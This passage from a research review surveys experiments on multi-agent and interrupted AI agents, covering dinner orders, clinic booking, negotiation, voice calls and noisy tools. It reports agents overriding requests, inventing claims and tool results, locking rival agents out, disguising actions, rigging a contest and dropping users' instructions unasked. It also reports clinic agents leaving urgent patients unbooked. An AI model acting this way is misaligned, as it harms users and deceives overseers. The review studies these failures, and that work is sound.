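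That last comparison is uneven because the lead was instructed to put the budget where it would do the most good and to avoid an equal split, while the coordinator was instructed to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done just as well.

The release queue results suggest that the instructions mattered more than having a lead. In the hardest of the three scenarios, adding a lead without guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. The teams had trouble with the order of work. They merged the more valuable of two fixes first 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for coordinators. When the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the last fix on the list at the start, both models averaged 97% over the three scenarios. Opus 5 teams that knew the priorities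 did about as well without a lead. These remedies were tested only about five times per scenario, and they require a person to have already decided whose work comes last.

### A message that arrives after the order

The group-order environment shows how a request can get lost even when an agent passes it on. In one scenario, Elena, Darius, Wen and Tomas share a dinner order capped at $92, and the courier stops taking orders after 21 minutes. Darius has coeliac disease. Only his agent can read a note saying that the team should not spend its budget on the expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain gluten-free sides are a good dinner. An order that follows the note and feeds everyone else properly costs $91.90.

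A run can go wrong like this:

1. Elena's agent opens the shared cart, which makes it the only agent that can check out.
2. Darius's agent reads the note and sends the request to Elena's agent.
3. Elena's agent is in the middle of a turn, which can include many tool calls. The harness holds the message until that turn ends.
4. Still in the same turn, Elena's agent puts a certified dish on Darius's line, sees that everyone has food and places the order.
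5. The turn ends, and the message reaches Elena's agent too late.

Across all 25 scenarios and four models, the agent that placed the order had received the request from another agent or from its own user in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order. But in only 47% to 67% of those runs was the request in the agent's context (the text its model could read) when it placed the order. The final order respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in the context, compared with 19% to 36% when it was missing.

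Late messages therefore explain only part of the problem, because agents also disregarded many requests they had already received. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made what Paliskara and colleagues call an override, which is a change that goes against a request and leaves the requester worse off, such as adding a dish that the person declined. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 overrides. Editing one order hundreds of times is spamming through actions, but the score depends only on the final order.

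In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, at least one agent made a claim about a person's wishes, health or history that nothing it had read supported. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that overrides or these unsupported claims caused the low scores.

To test remedies, they reran failed team runs with one change at a time. The table gives the percentage of reruns in which the request was respected.

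| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| No checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| The same block, plus notes on each person's items and approval by each person's agent | 78.9 | 72.0 |

Almost half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when repeated unchanged, so a single failure is weak evidence about a team. A lead had helped with the budget, but putting one in charge of the checkout made no difference, since a lead can place an order too early as easily as any other agent.

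Blocking checkout worked much better. A few lines of code in the ordering tool reject the order while messages are waiting. This beat a plain repeat by about 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Adjusting for whether the agent had the request in its context reduced the advantage to at most 10 and 17 points, respectively. This is consistent with unread messages being the main fault, though such an adjustment can't prove it.

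Written rules helped less than coordinators did. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent house rules, such as not to check out before everyone had something in the order and not to change another person's items without approval from that person's agent. In new runs, the share of orders that respected the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, well below the 88% and 75% reached with coordinators. Overrides occurred in 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 58% of the Sonnet 5 runs. More than 90% of the overrides to another person's items came before that person's agent had sent any message, so the agents were breaking the approval rule in their instructions. As with private data in Harness-MU, a rule enforced by software was more reliable than one the model only read.

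### A clinic where silent teams did as well or better

In the clinic, the agents work as booking staff, each responsible for one caller. The calendar is full, so an urgent patient can be seen only if an agent reschedules someone's routine appointment.

Dennis Ashfold, 77, takes warfarin, a blood thinner that some antibiotics make dangerously strong. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. In the easy version of the scenario, he phones and says a dentist has just put him on such an antibiotic. In the hard version, he asks only to postpone next week's test. His daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent at the end of a call about her own inhaler, and one agent has to combine information from both calls with the chart.

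When the patient explained everything, GPT-5.6-sol teams scored 93% and its coordinators scored 97%. Spreading the facts over several calls lowered those scores to 57% and 93%. Opus 5 teams trailed their coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both versions, so missing information can't be the main explanation for their gap.

Opus 5 teams also did better without messages. On the runs that both arrangements completed, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and communicating teams 69.5%. For Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. GPT-5.6-terra was the only model whose teams did better with messages, by about 3 points. The silent teams ran only five times per scenario, but the 95% interval for the Opus 5 difference is 9 to 14 points.

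The silent agents still shared a calendar and could leave notes on a patient's record for the next agent that opened it. In this harness, sending a message ended the sender's turn, so an agent that wrote to a colleague before booking its patient had to wait to book. Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether this delay caused the difference.

Many agents failed to act on what they knew. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed an urgent patient in the scattered version, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the morning. Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients on a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer alternatives, such as a place on the waiting list or self-care advice. They ended the call politely without arranging the treatment the patient needed that day.

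GPT-5.6-terra agents in silent teams stopped replying. The harness stopped calling on an agent after five empty replies in a row, which happened in 118 of 120 runs. As a result, 75 phone calls went unanswered in the scattered version.

The strongest remedy was a set of three instructions: check which routine bookings could move before offering an alternative to an appointment today, act on information about a patient even when it comes from somebody else, and book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not receive these instructions, scored 84.3% and 74.2%. This shows that the teams could do the job, but not whether they would beat a coordinator given the same instructions. The instructions also address failures seen in these same 24 scenarios, so they might help less elsewhere.

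### How much the comparison can show

A coordinator reads everyone's requests and, in the dinner scenario, everyone's private notes, so part of its advantage over a team of agents is better information. People can provide that information only if they are willing to let one agent see it all. Colleagues in one office might accept that, but patients or rival firms often could not.

The choice of scenarios may also favour coordinators. During development, Paliskara and colleagues kept clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80% of the time, but they didn't select scenarios by how well teams handled them. They also left out many runs in which the model provider's service failed, including every communicating-team run with Opus 5 in three budget scenarios.

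Claude models judged whether an agent had consent to stop a job and whether it had invented a claim, and nobody compared those judgements with people's. The rates of takeovers and invented claims are therefore uncertain. The main scores avoid this problem because programs computed them from logs of what the agents did. For the budget and the release queue, the scores depend on values that the researchers assigned to each job. When the researchers rescored the runs with different values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority, the number of scenarios that the coordinator won almost always stayed within two of the original count for each model.

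Few groups will be able to repeat the work, because running each MAMUBench scenario once with a communicating Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Agents with incompatible orders

One experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gave three agents orders that could not all be carried out. The agents ran on the same model, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them had any information about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times per model.

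With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, protected their own, and in many runs disguised what they were doing or locked each other out of the system. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one side won by force, all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict was never settled. In most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one side won by force or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

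Many truces began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. The agents then apologised in notes to each other, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. Stopping to ask was not freezing, because only a person could say which language was wanted.

Even when the agents reached a truce, the outcome could be bad. In some runs, Mythos agents first locked the others out and only later restored their access, so their greater skill also made them quicker to use force. In others, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The losing agents then dropped their users' instructions without asking the users.

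Anthropic based the setup on behaviour it had seen in real use, but did not compare it with a setup that had a coordinator. A single agent that received all three orders would have detected the contradiction immediately. The conflict also depended on permissions, because agents can win by removing each other's access only if they are allowed to remove it.

Competition for a shared service led to spamming on a much larger scale. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. As the queue became more crowded, each agent had a reason to try more often, and together they made the queue nearly useless. In a later live trial, agents kept each other busy with loops of replies.

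### Getting a good deal for one person

A team can also fail because its members give in too easily. Two Microsoft projects tested how well an agent represents its user against someone who wants the opposite.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors, and businesses' agents answer questions and make offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gains

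$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where *P* is the price paid and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. *V* is what the customer would pay to have the need met, set at twice the average price of the items. If the food normally costs $12, then *V* is $24. A suitable order for $10 is worth $14 to the customer, and the same order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating they required is worth −$10.

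The buying agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. The third offer's share was often close to 0%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business's position in the search results made little difference for the stronger models, so the bias came from the timing of offers rather than a general preference for the first item on a list. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from lower prices or better food.

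Taking the first offer can harm customers only when some offers are better than others. The harm probably grows with the number of businesses, because a longer list makes a poor early offer more likely. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the first-offer bias and the confusion of a longer list both contributed. When each agent instead received the three best matches for its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

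Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested several newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two simpler tasks. In one, the agent arranges a meeting with the agent of someone whose time preferences are the reverse of its user's. In the other, it haggles with a seller over the price of one product. Gemini 3 Flash always acts as the other party and makes the first proposal.

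The benchmark scores how much of the available value the agent wins for its user:

$$\text{outcome optimality} = \frac{v - v_{\text{worst}}}{v_{\text{best}} - v_{\text{worst}}}.$$

Here *v* is the value of the deal to the user, and the other two terms are the values of the best and worst deals that both sides could accept. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would go as low as $60. A price of $95 saves the buyer $5 out of a possible $40, for a score of 0.125.

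The agents booked nearly every meeting and closed nearly every sale. But in the price negotiations, all the models scored at or near zero, which means the seller got almost everything. A test that checked only whether the agents finished the task would have found almost nothing wrong.

A second score, due diligence, is the share of decisions that match what a simple, careful negotiator would do, such as checking the available information and making a counteroffer. It helps separate carelessness from lack of skill. GPT-4.1 negotiated carelessly and got a poor price in 95% of the sales. The other three models mostly negotiated carefully but still got a poor price in about 90% of their sales. They did better at scheduling, where Gemini 3 Flash worked carefully and got a good result in 90% of tasks.

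Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for prices. GPT-4.1's scores barely changed.

Training can do more. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of bargaining, including both tasks from Microsoft's benchmark. Training raised the share of negotiations in which the model, as a buyer, opened below its own target price from 3% to 78%. Across the six tasks, the trained model's average result for its user was 0.627, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. This suggests that easy concessions are typical of general-purpose assistants rather than a limit of small models.

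But an agent that bargains better could still be a worse teammate. An agent trained only to win as much as possible for Viktor would have reason to defend all ten of his computing jobs, even though the budget requires it to give some up. Darius asked for less than his share, so an agent that fought to get him the certified brisket would have failed him. Microsoft acknowledges that its scores ignore the relationship between the two sides, including cases where a compromise is the right result.

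### When a team does better

Adding agents does not always worsen performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Each system had the same tools and a matched allowance of reasoning tokens, averaging about 4,800 per attempt, so a team could not do better just by using more tokens.

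Teams of agents did better than a single agent on work that divides into separate parts, such as financial analysis in which one agent studies revenue while another studies costs. They did worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Coordination overhead also did more harm on tasks with many tools. When the total number of tokens is fixed, every message between agents uses tokens that a single agent could spend on the task. The number of turns rose as a power of the number of agents, while the benefit of more frequent messages levelled off.

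Better models may need teams less. The study appeared in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* summarizes an earlier round with 180 configurations and reports that adding agents often stops helping at some point and can make results worse.

All the agents in these benchmarks worked on one task with one goal, so the gains don't show that people with competing wishes should each have an agent. They do suggest which jobs would suffer least from being split among agents. Eight agents could safely look up eight people's dietary needs at the same time, but choosing the restaurant and paying are more like the sequential planning tasks, because each decision limits the next.

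Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects was easy to divide among agents, because one agent missing a flaw didn't harm the others' work. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were in places the separate agents had not been told to search, and where both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage came mostly from letting agents choose where to search.

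Once agents had to build on each other's work, the results were weaker. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents write a computer game together, and all the games were bad. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

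Agents with a common goal did not always share what they knew, either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case.

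## Experiments and usage records on interruptions

An interruption can also spoil a task when the agent serves only one person. Someone who has ordered lunch may change the order while the agent is working on it, or write "just get me something now". On a phone call, they may start speaking while the agent is still reading out the menu. Researchers have mostly tested changed requests, demands for an immediate answer and overlapping speech separately.

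### A request that changes halfway

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested changed requests with a benchmark called InterruptBench. It uses 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, a part of WebArena that people have checked by hand. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed opening request and a later message that repairs it, and the researchers reviewed the results. The message can make three kinds of change:

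- An addition supplies a missing detail. For example, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland.
- A revision corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date or product.
- A retraction removes a condition, such as an extra search filter.

The agent first carries out the flawed request to the end. If that takes 20 actions, the harness replays the first 12 (60%), inserts the message and lets the agent continue. The agent keeps its history, and the website stays as the agent left it.

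The main measure, SR(*k*), is the share of tasks that the agent finishes correctly within *k* actions of the interruption:

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\tau_i \le k].$$

*N* is the number of tasks, and τ*ᵢ* is the number of actions the agent takes after the message until it succeeds at task *i*. The term in the sum is 1 if τ*ᵢ* is at most *k* and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and succeeds at four, taking 4, 7, 9 and 18 actions after the message. Then SR(5) is 20%, SR(10) is 60% and SR(30) is 80%.

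Most of the recovery happened within about ten actions. After additions, Opus 4.5 had finished about 50% of the tasks by the tenth action and 55% by the thirtieth. The table gives final success rates in percent, calculated from the paper's outcome counts. Figures in brackets are for runs in which the agent got the same flawed request but no message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
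| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

Agents that didn't receive the message almost never succeeded when the opening request contained a mistake, but they did better when it contained only an extra condition. Zou and colleagues wanted every message to change the correct answer, so a 30% success rate without one suggests that some retractions were unnecessary or that some answers passed the checking program by luck.

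The Randyland task shows how an agent can receive a message and still fail to act on it. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported the times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field, had the map recalculate the routes, and then answered.

Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but all six models wrote more text. The increase ranged from 38 tokens per task for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku 4.5, 44% more than Haiku wrote without the message. Haiku's extra text was mostly wasted, because the increase was largest on tasks it failed with or without the message. Retractions shortened the work. Opus 4.5 took about eight fewer actions per task, probably because it could stop looking for something that met the extra condition.

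### The cost of learning something late

The figures in brackets show how much the message helped, compared with an agent that never receives it and so works on the wrong request. They don't show how much the delay hurt. Measuring that would require a run in which the agent has the complete request from the start, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one. The delay lowered Opus 4.5's score by 5 points if it would have finished 60% of the tasks in such a run, and by 20 points if it would have finished 75%.

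In one experiment, each opening request had three faults, and three later messages corrected them one at a time. Opus 4.5 finished 21% of the tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. More interruptions seem to help here only because each one brings the agent closer to the full request. After the third message, Opus 4.5 had all the information it had after a single addition in the main experiment, where it finished 55% of the tasks. Sonnet 4.5 finished 3 percentage points fewer tasks with three messages than with one addition, and Haiku 4.5 did no worse. The opening requests were also more misleading than in the main experiment, so the drop for Opus may not come from the number of messages.

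Zou and colleagues also moved the message to different points in the run. They report that large models did better with late messages and smaller models with early ones. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. But the results for smaller models appear to contain a copying error. Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical scores on all five websites at three of the four positions. When the message came three fifths of the way through, Haiku scored 28%, far from its 38% in the main experiment and close to DeepSeek's 30%, so the repeated figures are probably DeepSeek's.

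All the messages in InterruptBench came from the agent's only user, and the correct response was to follow every one. An agent that always obeyed the latest message would therefore do well on this test. But in the group lunch chat, the same agent would raise the spending cap as soon as Tom suggested it.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted this reasoning. They first let a model solve a problem normally. Then they cut its reasoning at a point between 10% and 90% of the original length, inserted text and let the model continue. They used the inserted text to end the reasoning, ask the model to hurry or correct the problem.

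The main experiments used three open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems without tools, so they tested only the model, not a complete agent. A harness that delivers messages only between steps, like the one in *ARE*, would never interrupt a model in this way.

Accuracy was generally higher the later the researchers stopped the reasoning. After early stops on hard problems, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one example, a model had to write a program that finds which roads are essential to the shortest route. It filled the program with dozens of comments, trying out one condition after another and twice writing that it was stuck. A user who had asked for an immediate answer would have had to wait while the model wrote these comments.

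Requests to hurry caused a failure that the paper calls panic, in which the model stops reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. On hard problems, these requests lowered accuracy by up to 30%. In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of these wins the grand prize. The chance of a grand prize, given any prize, is therefore 1 in 115. When asked to hurry, the model repeated both counts correctly but gave the chance as 1 in 105.

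In runs with a request to hurry, the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, stopped abruptly more often than the 20-billion-parameter version (53% compared with 31%).

For the corrections, Wu and colleagues changed each problem and then sent an update that restored the original. One original problem describes a triangle with two sides of length 8 and a third side of whole-number length, and asks for the greatest possible perimeter, which is 31. The changed version has two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length, and asks for the least perimeter, which is 22. A model that ignores the update will answer 22.

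This design does measure how much accuracy a model loses by receiving information late, because the comparison is with a model that had the original problem from the start. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning. Most of the errors came from what the paper calls self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and returns to the old problem. In one case, the user corrected the range of a jury's scores from 0–*y* to 1–*y*. The model reread the original statement, noted that it conflicted with the correction, and kept switching between the two.

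Adding a short statement in the model's own voice that the update really came from the user removed the drop on the two easier maths sets and reduced it on harder maths and programming. Even with the extra reasoning, models usually wrote less in total than if they had started again. In a group chat, it would be risky for the harness to add this statement to every message, because unverified messages would be presented as the user's. The harness would have to verify the sender first.

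Outsiders can't edit the reasoning of most commercial models, so Wu and colleagues could only imitate the experiment with GPT-5.4-Mini. They switched off its built-in reasoning and had it write out its reasoning as part of the answer. The same three failures appeared, though the model was much weaker in this mode than in normal use.

### Talking over a voice agent

On a phone call, an agent has to decide whether a sound is an interruption. It should stop talking when the caller says "No, the other one", but not when the caller coughs, says "mm-hmm" or speaks to someone else in the room.

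In τ-voice, Sierra turned 278 of its customer-service tasks into simulated phone calls. The agent and the caller exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so both can speak at once. In the clean version, callers have American accents, the line has no background noise and nobody interrupts. The realistic version adds other accents, street noise, dropped audio, interruptions, coughs and side remarks.

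Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% of the tasks in clean calls and 26% to 38% in realistic ones. Sierra also added the difficulties one at a time to the 114 retail tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| With varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
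| With interruptions, coughs and side remarks | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| Everything together | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Overlapping speech and stray sounds lowered the score of Google's agent by 11 points and OpenAI's by 14. xAI's agent gained 4 points, but with so few tasks that could easily be chance. Because these calls combined interruptions, coughs and side remarks, the drops can't be attributed to interruptions alone.

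In one call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, the agent made several of the possible mistakes. When the caller cut in to choose the jigsaw first, the agent stopped talking but then stayed silent for five seconds. Later the caller said "give me a moment" to somebody else, and the agent broke off to answer. When the caller interrupted again to confirm an order number, the agent kept talking. It correctly kept talking through an "mm-hmm".

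The three agents tended either to respond too readily or to fail to respond when they should. OpenAI's agent always replied and nearly always stopped talking when the caller interrupted, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and side remarks it should have ignored. Google's agent ignored 54% of them, but it more often failed to reply or to stop talking when interrupted. xAI's agent started speaking before the caller had finished in 84% of turns. A developer who measured only how readily an agent responds would choose OpenAI's, even though it also responds to most background sounds.

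These agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, and voice agents have improved quickly since. Sierra reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduces a model that processes incoming and outgoing audio together and passes harder reasoning to a text model. GPT‑Live‑1 reached 84.7% on Sierra's English voice tasks, about the same as the best text agents in spring 2026.

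### Losing the rest of the task

Newer voice agents still lose track of unfinished work. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Live-1 and four other commercial agents. In the main tests, a simulated caller makes five requests, such as checks before a car journey, and the agent's tools take 5 to 60 seconds to return results. While the tools are running, the caller asks for one result first, withdraws a request or adds a sixth. The table gives the percentage of calls in which the agent reported every result the caller still wanted. Each figure is based on 20 calls, so one call changes it by 5 percentage points.

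| Agent | No change | New priority | Withdrawal | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 55 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The new-priority calls are the fairest comparison because the caller wants the same five results as in the calls with no change. Average completion fell from 80% to 68% in these calls, so the interruption itself seems to have made agents drop other work. When the caller added a request, the average fell to 59%, but agents then had six results to report. If each result had the same independent chance of being reported as in the calls with no change, about 77% of the six-result calls would have been complete, so the extra request alone doesn't explain the drop.

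All five agents usually reported the added result, and three always did. Those three would have earned a perfect score on a test that checked only whether the agent followed the new instruction, even though they forgot earlier requests. Other changes were harder to follow. GPT-Live-1 left out the withdrawn result in only 40% of calls, and GPT Realtime 2 reported the priority result first in only 10%. After a change, Grok and Gemini sometimes invented results for tools that were still running.

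He and colleagues also had the caller interrupt a five-item spoken report. When the caller asked for a pause, the agents resumed the report 74% of the time on average. When the caller asked a question, every agent answered it, but they went back to the report only 49% of the time. To resume at the right place, an agent has to track how much of its speech the caller has heard. Some of the audio it has sent may not have played yet when the caller interrupts, and if the agent counts that audio as heard, it skips that part of the report. GPT-Live-1 left out 7% of the information after a question, while GPT Realtime 2 left out 80%.

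The calls had no background noise, so this experiment tests how well the agents keep track of the task rather than how well they hear. The harness also affected the results. Grok's callers waited longest for an update, partly because its official interface required all the tools to finish before the agent could report anything.

### How often people interrupt agents

In all these experiments, researchers decided when to interrupt. Records of real use show how often people interrupt agents and why, though the detailed records come almost entirely from programming.

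Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often people interrupted turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9%. But experienced people also let the agent run without approving individual actions more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for newer users.

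Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a rising interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent is getting worse.

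Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% changed the requirements. These percentages are approximate because Claude sorted the reasons and privacy rules prevented people from checking the underlying conversations.

Independent records show a similar rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. People interrupted 4.5% of turns, or a little over one interruption for every two sessions. They objected much more often after the agent had stopped, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in 45.7% of turns. An experiment that counts only messages sent while the agent is working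 would miss most of this feedback.

People in these sessions more often corrected details than changed their goal. A change of mind dominated 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026), which covers 11,579 programming sessions, reports that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined it as they went. InterruptBench's additions and revisions therefore resemble common behaviour, while a sudden change of goal is less typical.

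The two sets of records can both be right about how often agents ask for help, though they seem to disagree. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask. People interrupt only about one turn in twenty, so an agent could ask more often than that and still ask rarely.

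A higher rate of questions also doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. When Claude Code stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%. Anthropic's records don't show whether each question prevented a serious mistake or held up work that the agent could have finished alone.

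## Noisy context, faulty tools and a world that keeps moving

Much of what reaches an agent in real use is less helpful than an interruption that gives it information it needs. It may be a remark about another topic, a spam email or a record with half its fields missing. The world can also change while the agent is deciding what to do. Researchers have added both difficulties to tasks with known answers. They have also tested what happens when a user gives a clear request one piece at a time.

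### Adding noise without making the task impossible

Wang and colleagues built AgentNoiseBench by identifying common and harmful kinds of noise in logs of conversations between users and agents, then adding this noise to existing benchmarks. These include τ²-Bench and VitaBench, which covers tasks such as food delivery. In one example, a traveller asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the correct answer is one.

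| Source | Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguity | The traveller asks about suitcases without mentioning the reservation |
| User | Contradiction | The traveller thinks the limit is "either one or three" |
| User | Redundancy | The traveller asks the same question twice |
| User | Topic drift | The traveller also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | The traveller asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable |
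| Tool | Failure | The reservation system is unavailable |
| Tool | Incomplete result | The record lacks the cabin class |
| Tool | Wrong result | The record shows first class and three suitcases |
| Tool | Misleading result | A note in the record claims that passengers can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundancy | The record includes timestamps and log numbers |

A language model writes the noise, following a prompt θ. Wang and colleagues keep that model fixed and search for the prompt that does the most harm:

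$$\theta_{\text{best}} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\max}\ L\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, G(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S\big(G(x;\theta)\big) = 1.$$

Here *x* is the original message or tool result, and *G*(*x*; θ) is the noisy version. *L* measures how far performance falls for a reference agent, *A*_ref, which is a strong model such as OpenAI's o3. *S* is 1 if the task is still solvable and 0 if it isn't. After the search, every tested model gets noise written with the same prompt.

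The solvability rule matters because no agent could answer the traveller if the reservation system failed on every call. The task is fair only if a later call works or another tool holds the same figure. The record with three suitcases is harder to handle, because an agent has no reason to doubt it until it checks another source.

Because the search selects for harmful noise, the results don't estimate how much agents' success rates fall under ordinary conditions. An airline's system that fails once in a thousand calls might barely change an agent's success rate. The results also don't set an upper limit on the loss, since noise designed to confuse one model may miss another model's weak points.

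The table gives percentage success rates on τ²-Bench for some of the 24 models, averaged over four attempts at each task. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise | Share of clean score lost to tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87 | 78 | 56 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73 | 65 | 57 | 22% |
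| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 71 | 64 | 48 | 32% |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 58 | 50 | 31 | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 30 | 46% |

Qwen3-Max had the best clean score, but GPT-5.2 did better once tools became unreliable. A team that chose a model by its clean score would have picked the weaker model for a service with unreliable tools.

### Why faulty tools did more damage

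Across all the models, the average success rate on τ²-Bench fell from 64% to 56% with user noise and to 42% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop with tool noise to errors the agent can't correct. The agent can look up the reservation if the traveller thinks the limit is one or three suitcases, but if the reservation record is wrong, it has no other source for the facts, and general knowledge about airlines can't supply them.

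They also measured entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what to write next. In clean runs, entropy fell as the agent worked through the task. User noise raised it mainly at the first step, while tool noise kept it high from the middle of the task onward. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that uncertainty caused the failures.

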